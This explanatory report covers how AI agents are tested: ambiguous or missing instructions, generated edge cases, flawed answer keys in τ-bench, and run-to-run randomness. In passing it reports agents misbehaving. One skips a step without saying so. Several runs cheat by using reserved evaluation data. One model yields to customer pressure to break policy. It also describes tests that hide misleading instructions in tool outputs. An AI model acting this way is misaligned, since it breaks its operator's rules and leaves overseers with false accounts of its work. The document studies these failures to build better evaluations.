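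For example, in one task the agent must report the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must produce a suitable summary instead, and in the version with a missing goal, it gets the file's name but no instruction about what to produce. In another task the agent must produce a sales report, and in the altered versions it is unclear which of several data sources it should trust.

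Huang and colleagues tested five models with each of four scaffolds. They ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent both completed the intended task and obeyed the intended rules, which they judged separately.

| What the agent is told | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it needs | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
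| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal or context mostly stops agents from finishing. Unclear rules are more dangerous because they barely affect completion, so the user receives finished work with no sign that the agent did something forbidden to produce it.

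Agents obeyed the rules in almost 99% of runs when they had the full specification, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that they ignore rules. No agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't been told about. The altered versions are also harsh because nobody answers the agent's questions, so an agent that sensibly stops to ask what the user wants will usually fail.

To correct for this, Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every question had received a complete answer. They replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same agent's average on the fully specified task. Estimated success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing rules it rose only to 3.2%. The gains are limited because the agents seldom asked. When information was unclear or missing, they asked in about one run in ten with three of the scaffolds and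 in 27% of runs with the fourth, NullClaw, so a developer can influence this behaviour without changing the model.

Agents also struggled to repeat their successes. Across the six altered versions, the average agent solved about 31% of tasks in at least one of three runs, but 10% in all three. The ranking on complete requests was a poor guide to performance on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information but came fourth and fifth of the five models without it. The estimated answers to the models' questions didn't change that order.

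### Rewording and failing tools

A request can also be complete but oddly phrased, or a tool can break while the agent is working. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests both, along with repeated runs. It has 20 simple tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task is tested in its original wording and at two levels of rewording, with and without fault injection (deliberately making tools fail during a test). Gupta ran every combination twice with two scaffolds and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A further experiment on individual faults brought the total to 1,280 runs.

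Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Failures rose from 5 to 19 in 160 runs, so the effect is probably real, though it rests on just 20 tasks. Stronger rewording could add irrelevant details or a correction partway through the request, as well as use synonyms and change the order. Combined with faults, it lowered the success rate to 84%.

The evidence on faults alone is less consistent. Gupta concludes that faults do more damage than rewording and reports declines of 7.5% and 10% for the two scaffolds. But in the separate experiment, agents facing a mixture of faults succeeded 96.25% of the time. They handled timeouts best, at 98.75%, and errors for making too many requests worst, at 93.75%. Each type of fault had 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

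Both models are now old, and the tasks were easy for them even at the time. But Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern: injected faults had little effect on most models, while rewording still hurt many.

CAR-bench offers some contrary evidence on wording. Its simulated drivers differ in age, technical knowledge and manner, from commanding to chatty, but Kirmayr and colleagues found that agents' performance did not differ significantly across them. Agents may handle a change of tone more easily than irrelevant details or a correction halfway through.

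### Which departures hurt most

Current agents struggle most when information is missing, especially when they need to notice that a request is ambiguous. CAR-bench and AM-Bench both suggest this, as does *LoCar* (2026), another test of in-car assistants. In LoCar's longer conversations, Qwen3 scored 52% and 46% on asking for clarification in two subject areas, but between 86% and 100% on the other five skills, such as remembering earlier details and troubleshooting.

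Most of the 2025 models handled missing tools and data badly, but the problem now looks more manageable. GPT-5.5 did better on those tasks than on ordinary ones, even without extra help, and a few lines of code can check whether a tool exists. The remaining risk is that an agent skips a step without saying so, as GPT-5 did with the rear window.

Agents cope fairly well with brief tool failures and clearly stated prohibitions. In *LoCar*, 11 models averaged 85% on harmful navigation questions and 93% on harmful questions about the car, modestly below their 92% and 96% on understanding indirect requests. But Llama 3.3 70B scored only 58% on harmful navigation questions. A long policy full of conditions is harder to follow than a single clear prohibition, as the skipped weather checks in CAR-bench show.

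One plausible reason for these differences is that only some problems produce an error. A timeout returns an error message, and the agent can try again. An ambiguous request produces no error, because the fan accepts level 1 just as it accepts any other setting. If an airline customer has two upcoming flights and asks to cancel "my booking", the cancellation tool will accept either reservation number, and the agent will get a success message even if it picks the wrong one.

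## How are edge cases chosen, built and checked?

Some mistakes produce no error message, so a tester has to work out in advance which situations an agent might handle badly. Software testers have long looked for such situations by sorting inputs into classes, testing the limits of each class and combining conditions.

### Methods from software testing

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that a program should treat the same way. A ticket booked two hours ago and one booked twenty hours ago belong to the same class, because the airline's 24-hour rule lets both customers cancel. The tester needs only a few examples from each class.

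The airline allows a cancellation under any of four conditions, and each defines a class of test cases: the ticket was booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Tickets that meet none of these conditions form a fifth class. Insured tickets need a further split by whether the customer's reason is covered, not covered, or not yet given. Customers who have already flown part of the trip fall outside the four conditions, and the agent has to pass them to staff.

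A conventional program usually runs the same code for every member of a class, so testing one member gives good evidence about the others. This is less true of a language model, which may respond differently to two customers in the same class because one of them is angry or writes in fragments. Each class therefore needs several tests with different wording.

Boundary tests for the 24-hour rule would use tickets booked 23 hours and 59 minutes ago and 24 hours and one minute ago. It also helps to look for the point where a plausible mistake would start to produce wrong answers. For example, an agent might reason that a customer who booked yesterday must be within the 24 hours. This gives the right answer for reservation JK9O19, which was booked at 18:00 the day before and is 21 hours old, but the wrong one for a ticket booked at 09:00 the day before, which is 30 hours old.

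If meeting any one of four conditions entitles a customer to cancel, 15 of the 16 possible combinations allow cancellation. The number of combinations doubles with each added condition, so testers often use a smaller set in which every pair of values appears at least once. For four conditions, five tickets are enough: one that meets all four conditions, and four that each meet a different one. This set covers every pair but omits the only combination that forbids cancellation, in which no condition is met, so an agent that always cancels without checking would pass all five tests.

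A better set of five tickets replaces the one that meets every condition with one that meets none. Each of the other four then differs from it in a single fact, and that fact changes the right response from refusing to cancelling. Standards for the most critical aircraft software require tests built on this principle, called modified condition/decision coverage.

### Generating cases from a policy

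Writing such cases by hand is slow when a policy has dozens of rules. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at the software company SAP, that automates the work. A language model extracts rules from the agent's policy, and the system keeps the five most important. It then lists all 32 subsets of these five rules. Each subset specifies which rules a customer's request should challenge. The empty subset produces a happy path, and a subset of two rules produces a request that conflicts with both. A language model removes any logically impossible subsets.

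The system next chooses a sequence of tools for the agent to use and searches the database for customers and bookings that fit the scenario. For example, if the agent is supposed to refuse a cancellation, the ticket must be ineligible for one. If the search finds no match, the system tries other tools and rules. Once it finds a match, a model writes the customer's request and a list of statements that should be true of a correct run. A final check compares the details with the database and confirms that the agent can give the right response with the tools it has.

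In one of the resulting tasks, Olivia Parker wants to cancel her return flight and asks whether the airline owes her compensation. She has regular membership and an old, uninsured economy booking, so the agent should refuse both requests and explain why. In another, Monica Reed claims her flight has already left or been badly disrupted. The agent has to check the flight's status instead of simply believing her, and the status shows that the flight is still available.

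Abichandani and colleagues used these tasks mainly to improve agents. For each of three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 attempted 15 generated tasks eight times each, and the researchers trained six smaller models on its successful runs. They measured progress, a score that gives a run partial credit for each required statement it satisfies. Average progress rose for every model on every benchmark. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, it rose from 0.26 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5-3b, the weakest model, but only from 0.81 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-35b. Training the models on human-written tasks instead of generated ones made three of the six worse.

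Harder cases were not always more useful for training. Qwen2.5-3b attempted each task eight times, and its best progress, averaged over tasks, rose from 0.35 to 0.67 after training on cases that challenged one rule. The average was 0.24 after training on cases that challenged two rules, and 0.38 with three.

The test sets had only ten airline tasks, ten retail tasks and 15 tasks from ToolSandbox, a device-management benchmark. A gain of 0.01 on ten tasks means little by itself. The improvement in all 18 comparisons is stronger evidence, although the models were all tested on the same few tasks.

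In a further experiment, gains on generated tasks did not carry over to 21 human-written airline tasks. The researchers used 10, 30 and then 60 generated tasks to improve the scaffold of an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The agent's progress score kept rising on separate generated tasks. On the human-written tasks, it was 0.51 with 10 generated tasks, the same as before any changes, and 0.46 with 30 or 60.

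Some of the generated cases were also faulty. The automatic check rejected none of the airline tasks, but when the researchers read 15 failed airline runs, they attributed five of the failures to the task or its data. They also read ten airline runs that the grader had passed and could confirm only six as correct. One extracted rule forbade customers from exceeding their free baggage allowance, although the policy lets them buy extra bags for $50 each, so a task based on that rule would fail an agent that correctly sold a bag.

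The method also leaves much of the policy untested. Abichandani and colleagues counted 32 airline rules by hand, and the system uses only five. Even a rule on the list may go unchecked. In one task, Evan Calloway makes an ordinary booking that is supposed to test the rules about giving him the booking reference and listing baggage fees. Neither of the two statements used for grading mentions the reference or the fees.

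### Changing one part of an ordinary case

Another approach is to start with a working happy path and change one part of it. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, keep the customer's request the same and change what a tool returns. A language model first writes the request, the tool responses, the expected tool calls and the criteria for a good answer. It then alters a tool's response in one of five ways:

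- Bury the useful information in a very long response.
- Return an error, such as a failed login or an unavailable service.
- Return several plausible matches where the agent expects one.
- Hide instructions in the text that try to mislead the agent.
- Leave out some of the data.

In one example, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days, with their status, tracking numbers and delivery dates. In the ordinary case, the tool returns five orders. In the modified version, it returns only three, two of them missing details, along with a summary that still gives the total as five. The agent should report the three orders, say what is missing and point out that the total doesn't match the number of orders returned.

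Pairs like this allow a fair comparison, because a difference in success can't come from one request being harder than another. CAR-bench allows the same kind of comparison by removing a tool from a task the agent could otherwise complete. But Naik and colleagues combine the standard and modified scenarios in their main results and don't separate them in the appendix either.

The combined figure doesn't separate results on standard scenarios from results on modified ones. With one of the scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 of the 580 scenarios. It could have reached that total by passing all 398 standard scenarios and only 31 of the 182 modified ones (17%), or by passing every modified scenario and only 62% of the standard ones. The label "standard" is also broad, because the process for writing happy paths includes requests that omit key details so that the agent has to ask for them.

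A tester can also make changes that should have no effect on the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues reorder the fields in a tool's response, change the date format, or replace "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". These variants take little work to produce because the original answer key still applies. But changing a ticket from business class to economy may reverse the correct response, so the tester has to work out the answer again.

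### Cases from real conversations

Test cases written from rules and happy paths mostly uncover predictable problems, but real conversations also contain less predictable ones. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures found in bug reports and support requests, and prioritizing the failures that affect users most.

Anthropic also recommends testing both cases where an agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. Its engineers tested web search in Claude with questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

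An airline could look for edge cases in conversations that ended in a complaint, a transfer to staff or a refund that somebody later reversed. To turn one into a task, it would have to remove personal details and restore the booking to its state when the customer made the request. It would also need to check the expected response against its policy, because employees sometimes make exceptions. Many researchers can't do this because companies, concerned about privacy, rarely share their logs.

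Complaints about an airline's agent are more likely to reveal wrongly refused refunds than wrongly granted ones, because a customer who gets a refund she isn't owed has no reason to complain. The support team may therefore never hear about the errors that cost the airline most. To find them, staff would need to check a random sample of cancellations that appeared to go well.

### How selection can distort a score

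Generated cases can be unrealistic in ways that are easy to overlook. Olivia Parker booked her ticket in May 2024 for a flight in June 2026, although airlines rarely sell tickets more than about a year ahead. The agent should still refuse, but a careful one might suspect an error in the record. A case can also reveal its answer. In one ToolSandbox task, the description of the user's situation states that requests to turn on the device's connections "must be refused". If the simulated user passes this on, the agent can answer correctly without knowing the rule.

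The proportions are artificial as well. Of the 32 subsets of five rules, 26 contain at least two, so sampling them evenly would produce mostly requests that challenge several rules at once. Real customers probably make such requests much less often, so the airline would need to reweight the scores.

Choosing cases because an agent failed them creates a different problem. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 20 the first time. If a developer saves those 20 as a "hard" set and reruns the unchanged agent on them, the agent will pass about 16. A developer who had edited the prompt in between might think the edit had worked.

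A set of tasks chosen because one agent failed them is also unfair for comparing agents. That agent scores zero on the runs used to select the tasks, while a second agent with the same success rate will pass about 16 of the 20. Running both agents again makes the comparison fair if the first agent was merely unlucky, but not if the tasks expose a real weakness, because nobody has searched for the second agent's weaknesses in the same way. Choosing cases by their conditions, such as "uninsured and booked three days ago", avoids this bias.

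Benchmark designers may also discard tasks that are hard to grade. Naik and colleagues excluded scenarios with several equally valid solutions because their answer keys were unstable. Excluding such tasks makes grading more consistent but removes situations where the agent has to use judgement.

They also rejected a request for the refund status of every order a customer had returned, because no tool can list returns. But one tool can list all of a customer's orders and another can look up the return status of any order, so an agent could apparently check them one at a time. If that didn't work, the agent could still tell the customer what it couldn't find.

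A benchmark can keep tasks with several solutions by listing the acceptable outcomes. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this when they corrected τ-bench. In one booking task, the original answer key accepted only a reservation with no checked bags. The corrected key also accepts one with three free bags.

### Why answer keys fail at the edges

A small mistake is more likely to matter in an edge case than in an ordinary one. If a ticket is two hours old, an annotator can misjudge its age by several hours and still conclude correctly that the customer may cancel. If it is 23 hours old, the same mistake can reverse the answer. Edge cases also tend to depend on more details, such as an exception in the policy or the exact wording of the customer's instructions, and an error in any of them can make the task invalid.

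Graders can also make errors at boundaries. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. This penalised models that followed the instructions. In CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, a grader rejected "96.12" because it did not match the expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

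An agent may also find a good solution that the annotators missed. In a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked the run as a failure. It's debatable whether an airline would welcome this, and a test can't grade such a run correctly unless the airline first decides whether its agent may use loopholes.

### What audits of τ-bench found

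Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and corrected the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Two of the original keys required the agent to compensate customers for delayed flights, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Several others required the agent to cancel a reservation before confirming that it qualified or that the customer wanted to cancel it. They also found that the customer instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks lacked necessary detail.

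They estimate that these faults limited airline scores to about 70%. This limit is above 52%, the share of tasks with sound answer keys, because agents can still pass some of the faulty tasks. For example, if a key accepts only one of two valid outcomes, an agent that chooses that outcome still passes.

The table shows average success over three runs on the original airline tasks and on the repaired version.

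| Model | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The repaired version also has clearer customer instructions, so the corrected answer keys may not account for the whole change.

Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page, leaves out the faulty tasks and uses the other 26. The 13 agents listed have success rates between 32.1% and 83.1%, and five exceed 70%.

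Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, measured how much using such a clean subset changes scores. Before discovering the Amazon study, they had audited the same 50 tasks and found faults in 25. Across 13 agents, average pass^5 (the share of tasks an agent passed in all five runs) was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

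The doubling partly results from how the researchers looked for faults. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The models that helped with the audit considered only failed runs. This method can find answer keys that reject good answers, but not ones that accept bad answers, such as those that let an agent pass by doing nothing. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails would also raise the average even if those tasks had no faults.

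The better evidence is that the researchers give a specific fault for each task and that the two audits largely agree. Both flagged the same 20 tasks and accepted the same 21, so they agreed on 41 of the 50. Audits that flagged tasks at random would have agreed on about 25.

Ten of the 25 faults that Kirgis and colleagues found involve cancellations. In five of these, the answer key counts cancelling a booking as correct even though the policy doesn't allow it, so an agent that correctly refuses fails the task. Neither audit compares error rates for ordinary and edge cases, but we'd expect this pattern if answer keys were less reliable near the limits of a rule.

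Corrections can introduce errors too. In one task, Raj Sanchez claims that someone approved his cancellation over the phone. In the original answer key, the agent looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues added a cancellation to "reflect the user's prior approval". The original key seems more sensible, because an unverified phone call isn't one of the four conditions for cancelling, and if an agent believed every such claim, any customer could get a refund by making one.

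Language models can help with audits by listing suspicious tasks for people to check, but they flag too many. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks left after the faulty ones were removed, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo have similar pass^5 scores on the 25 tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to that pressure.

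Like τ-bench, BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, has errors in many of its tasks. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks that found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of those 68 tasks in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 unchanged.

### How to check a case

Suppose an airline wants to test its agent on a customer who booked an insured economy ticket three days ago. She wants to cancel because a meeting has moved, but her insurance covers only illness and bad weather. The agent should refuse. Before using the case, the airline can check it as follows.

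1. Name the rule and write a matching case. The rule here is that insurance must cover the customer's reason. In the matching case, the same customer is ill, so the agent should cancel. Everything else stays the same.

2. Check the starting state. Make the same database lookups that the agent would make, and confirm that the ticket is economy, the insurance is valid, the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. If the airline has cancelled it, she is entitled to cancel whatever her reason.

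3. Ask two people who know the policy to decide on the right response separately, without seeing the answer key. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If they disagree because the task is vague, rewrite it. If the policy is vague, as it is for a ticket that is exactly 24 hours old, ask the airline to settle the rule and leave the case out of the score until it does.

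4. Test the grader with runs whose correct result is already known. A model refusal should pass, and so should a refusal in different words. An agent that cancels every booking should fail this case, and an agent that does nothing should fail both versions. The second requirement means that the grader has to check for an explanation as well as an unchanged database.

5. Run several different agents several times and read the trajectories, including some that passed. Anthropic finds that when a strong model never succeeds in many attempts, the task is usually broken. Reading successful runs can reveal the opposite fault, a grader that accepts a bad answer.

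6. Keep a record of where the case came from, which condition it tests and how common that condition is among real customers, if anyone knows. If the answer key changes later, grade every agent again with the new key before comparing their scores.

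## Why do identical runs end differently, and how often?

Suppose a tester runs the airline agent five times on the same request for a cancellation that the rules forbid, with the same prompt, tools and database. The agent refuses in four runs and cancels the booking in the fifth. The agent itself may have caused the difference, because the model picks its words partly at random and the computers that run it don't always round numbers in the same way. The simulated customer may also have argued harder in the fifth run, or the grader may have judged the same behaviour differently.

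### Choosing words at random

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose an agent has only two options for its next word, "check" with a score of 2 and "cancel" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "check" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and to more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

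Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. For example, an agent that writes "check" will probably look up the fare rules and then have the result in its context when it decides whether to cancel.

Testers can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But if nothing else varies, five runs with the same seed will be identical, so testers can't use them to estimate how often the agent would fail with the other draws that customers will get.

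### Why runs still differ at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round as they add, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits might compute the score for "check" by adding 10.0 and four 0.04s, and the score for "cancel" by adding 10.0 and 0.1. The exact totals are 10.16 and 10.1, so "check" should win.

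If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds 0.04, it gets 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The same happens with the other three small numbers, so the total stays at 10.0. If it adds the small numbers to each other first, it gets 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2.

| Order of the additions | Score for "check" | Score for "cancel" | Token at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 10.0 | 10.1 | "cancel" |
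| Small numbers first | 10.2 | 10.1 | "check" |

Models add up thousands of binary numbers, and the rounding can be coarse. Many run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 10 are 0.0625 apart.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch because this is much faster than handling them one at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that when a batch is small, the software may split each long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy. When a batch is large, it can leave each sum to one core. An airline customer may therefore get a different reply depending on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

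A graphics processor's answer for one row of a matrix can change when it calculates that row as part of a larger batch. But if it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same answer each time. This is evidence against the popular explanation that identical runs differ because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

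Rounding can change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model choosing between "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Batching rarely changes a model's output at any one token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran the same texts through a small model alone and in batches of 32. The most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, always where the top candidates were nearly tied. Nothing changed when the texts were run alone a second time. If each token in a 1,000-token reply independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be about 85%. This is a rough estimate, because near-ties are more common in some texts than others.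 Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens, which would raise the chance further.

Short tests can therefore make a model look more repeatable than it is. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) asked four commercial models the same questions 100 times each at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 always gave identical answers, while GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini varied. But the answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the replies about Feynman would also have looked identical at that length.

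Developers who run their own models can largely remove this variation, but doing so takes more time or computing power. Thinking Machines Lab wrote code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds for a job the standard software did in 26. Calculating with 32-bit numbers also helps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens at that precision, but estimate that it takes about twice the memory and computing power. A third option is to stop grouping requests as they arrive, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. An airline that rents a model from another company usually can't use any of these methods.

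### From one token to a failed task

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much all this matters for agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and tested each combination at the developers' suggested temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

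The table shows the average score over ten evaluations and the standard deviation between them.

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
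| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0. If two companies had each published one of those two scores, most readers would have concluded that the company with 66.6% had the better agent. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after a single evaluation, and a later section covers how many runs it takes to confirm them.

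Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any of the six agents. The standard deviation was higher for four of them, but this may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is uncertain by about a quarter. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get more consistent results may therefore test a worse agent than the one customers will use.

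The overall scores are also steadier than the results on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scored between 31.6% and 37.0% in its ten evaluations at the suggested temperature. In five runs per task, it would on average solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% would have mixed results. The overall score varies much less because in each new evaluation some tasks change from failure to success while others change from success to failure.

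Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first differing token was the 5th at the suggested temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so removing random sampling delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

In the task django-9296, the agent has to add a method to Paginator, the part of the Django web framework that divides long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

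The agent then made a different tool call in each run, searching one file in the first and the whole directory in the second. In the first run, it had the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the broader search led the agent to examine the code more closely, and it put the method in the right place.

One pair of runs isn't enough to establish that the word "search" caused the first run to fail. The agent made many more choices after token 94, and any of them could have led it to misplace the method. To test whether the word mattered, the researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

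Early splits are also often harmless. Devstral-2 with nano-agent would solve about 49% of the tasks in all five runs, even though its runs diverge early too. On those tasks, many routes lead to a correct fix. An early split matters more when some of the likely routes fail.

### Some tasks vary much more than others

In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) pair 16 coding scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, to make 32 test cases. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each case and checked the results with tests and other fixed rules.

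| Passes in five runs | Test cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the 32 cases had mixed results over five runs. The agent passed 72.5% of all runs. If every case had the same chance of success, only about six would have passed all five times and about 26 would have been mixed. The variation is therefore concentrated in some of the cases, though Podivilov and colleagues overstate this a little when they describe the unstable cases as a small set. They chose GLM-5.1 partly because they expected a mid-range model to reveal instability, so the share of mixed cases may be lower for stronger agents.

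Newer and stronger agents still vary a lot. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The benchmark scores each run from 0 to 1 and sorts the scores into pass, partial and fail bands. For each agent, the researchers counted the tasks whose five runs didn't all fall in the same band.

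| Model | Tasks that changed band |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in five runs of a task about annotating genetic variants. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable agent overall, scored 1 in all five runs of a task about pricing stock options.

Variation between runs was also concentrated in a larger set of 87 tasks, which the researchers ran only with Sonnet. The median task's scores had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with an average of 0.35 for the tasks that changed band. Sonnet passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

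Only 25% of these 87 tasks changed band, compared with 46% of the 50 tasks in the first comparison, even though those 50 came from the same 87 and the agent's settings were the same. At the 25% rate, about 13 of 50 randomly selected tasks would change band, but 23 did for Sonnet. The ranking in the table could therefore change if the researchers repeated the whole exercise.

Sediqin and colleagues also analysed public leaderboard runs from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on 66 command-line tasks. Over five runs, 27% to 42% of the tasks, depending on the agent, passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those in at least one of the other four runs.

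### The same task 52 times

Five runs can show that a task is unstable, but they give only a rough picture of the range of results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, therefore ran one task hundreds of times. The agent starts with a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it can run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then score the finished program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight as riskier than a punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scores 0.7148.

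The main part of the study combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. Excluding ten runs that broke the data-use rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, so a single run's score depended about as much on chance as on the choice of agent.

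Because identical runs can end differently, comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents that used the same model, with three runs each, the worse agent came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They also found that a larger model clearly raised the average score, by 0.0091, but a team that ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

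Almost all of this variation arose while the agents were deciding what to try, rather than from the scoring. When the researchers retrained a finished program from scratch, its score changed by at most about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights added an uncertainty of roughly 0.0005.

A pass rate depends on where the designers set the pass mark as well as on how consistently the agent works. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a grader that checked only for improvement would have passed them all and might have hidden the variation. With a pass mark of 0.74, close to the average, the same agents would have looked very erratic.

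Repeating runs also helps testers catch rare rule violations. Of the ten rule-breaking runs, five trained the program on data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and the other five used information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten runs. At a rate of ten violations in 312 runs, a tester who ran each of the six agents once would have had only about an 18% chance of seeing one.

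The study covers only one machine learning task, so its exact figures won't apply to work with airline customers. It still shows that an agent can produce quite different work from the same instructions, even when nearly all of it is acceptable.

### Variation that comes from the test

A simulated user's messages also change between runs. The customer with reservation JK9O19 might accept a cancellation immediately in one run and ask for an exception first in another. Podivilov and colleagues don't separate variation caused by the user from variation caused by the agent, so some of the 16 mixed cases may be due to differences in what the user wrote.

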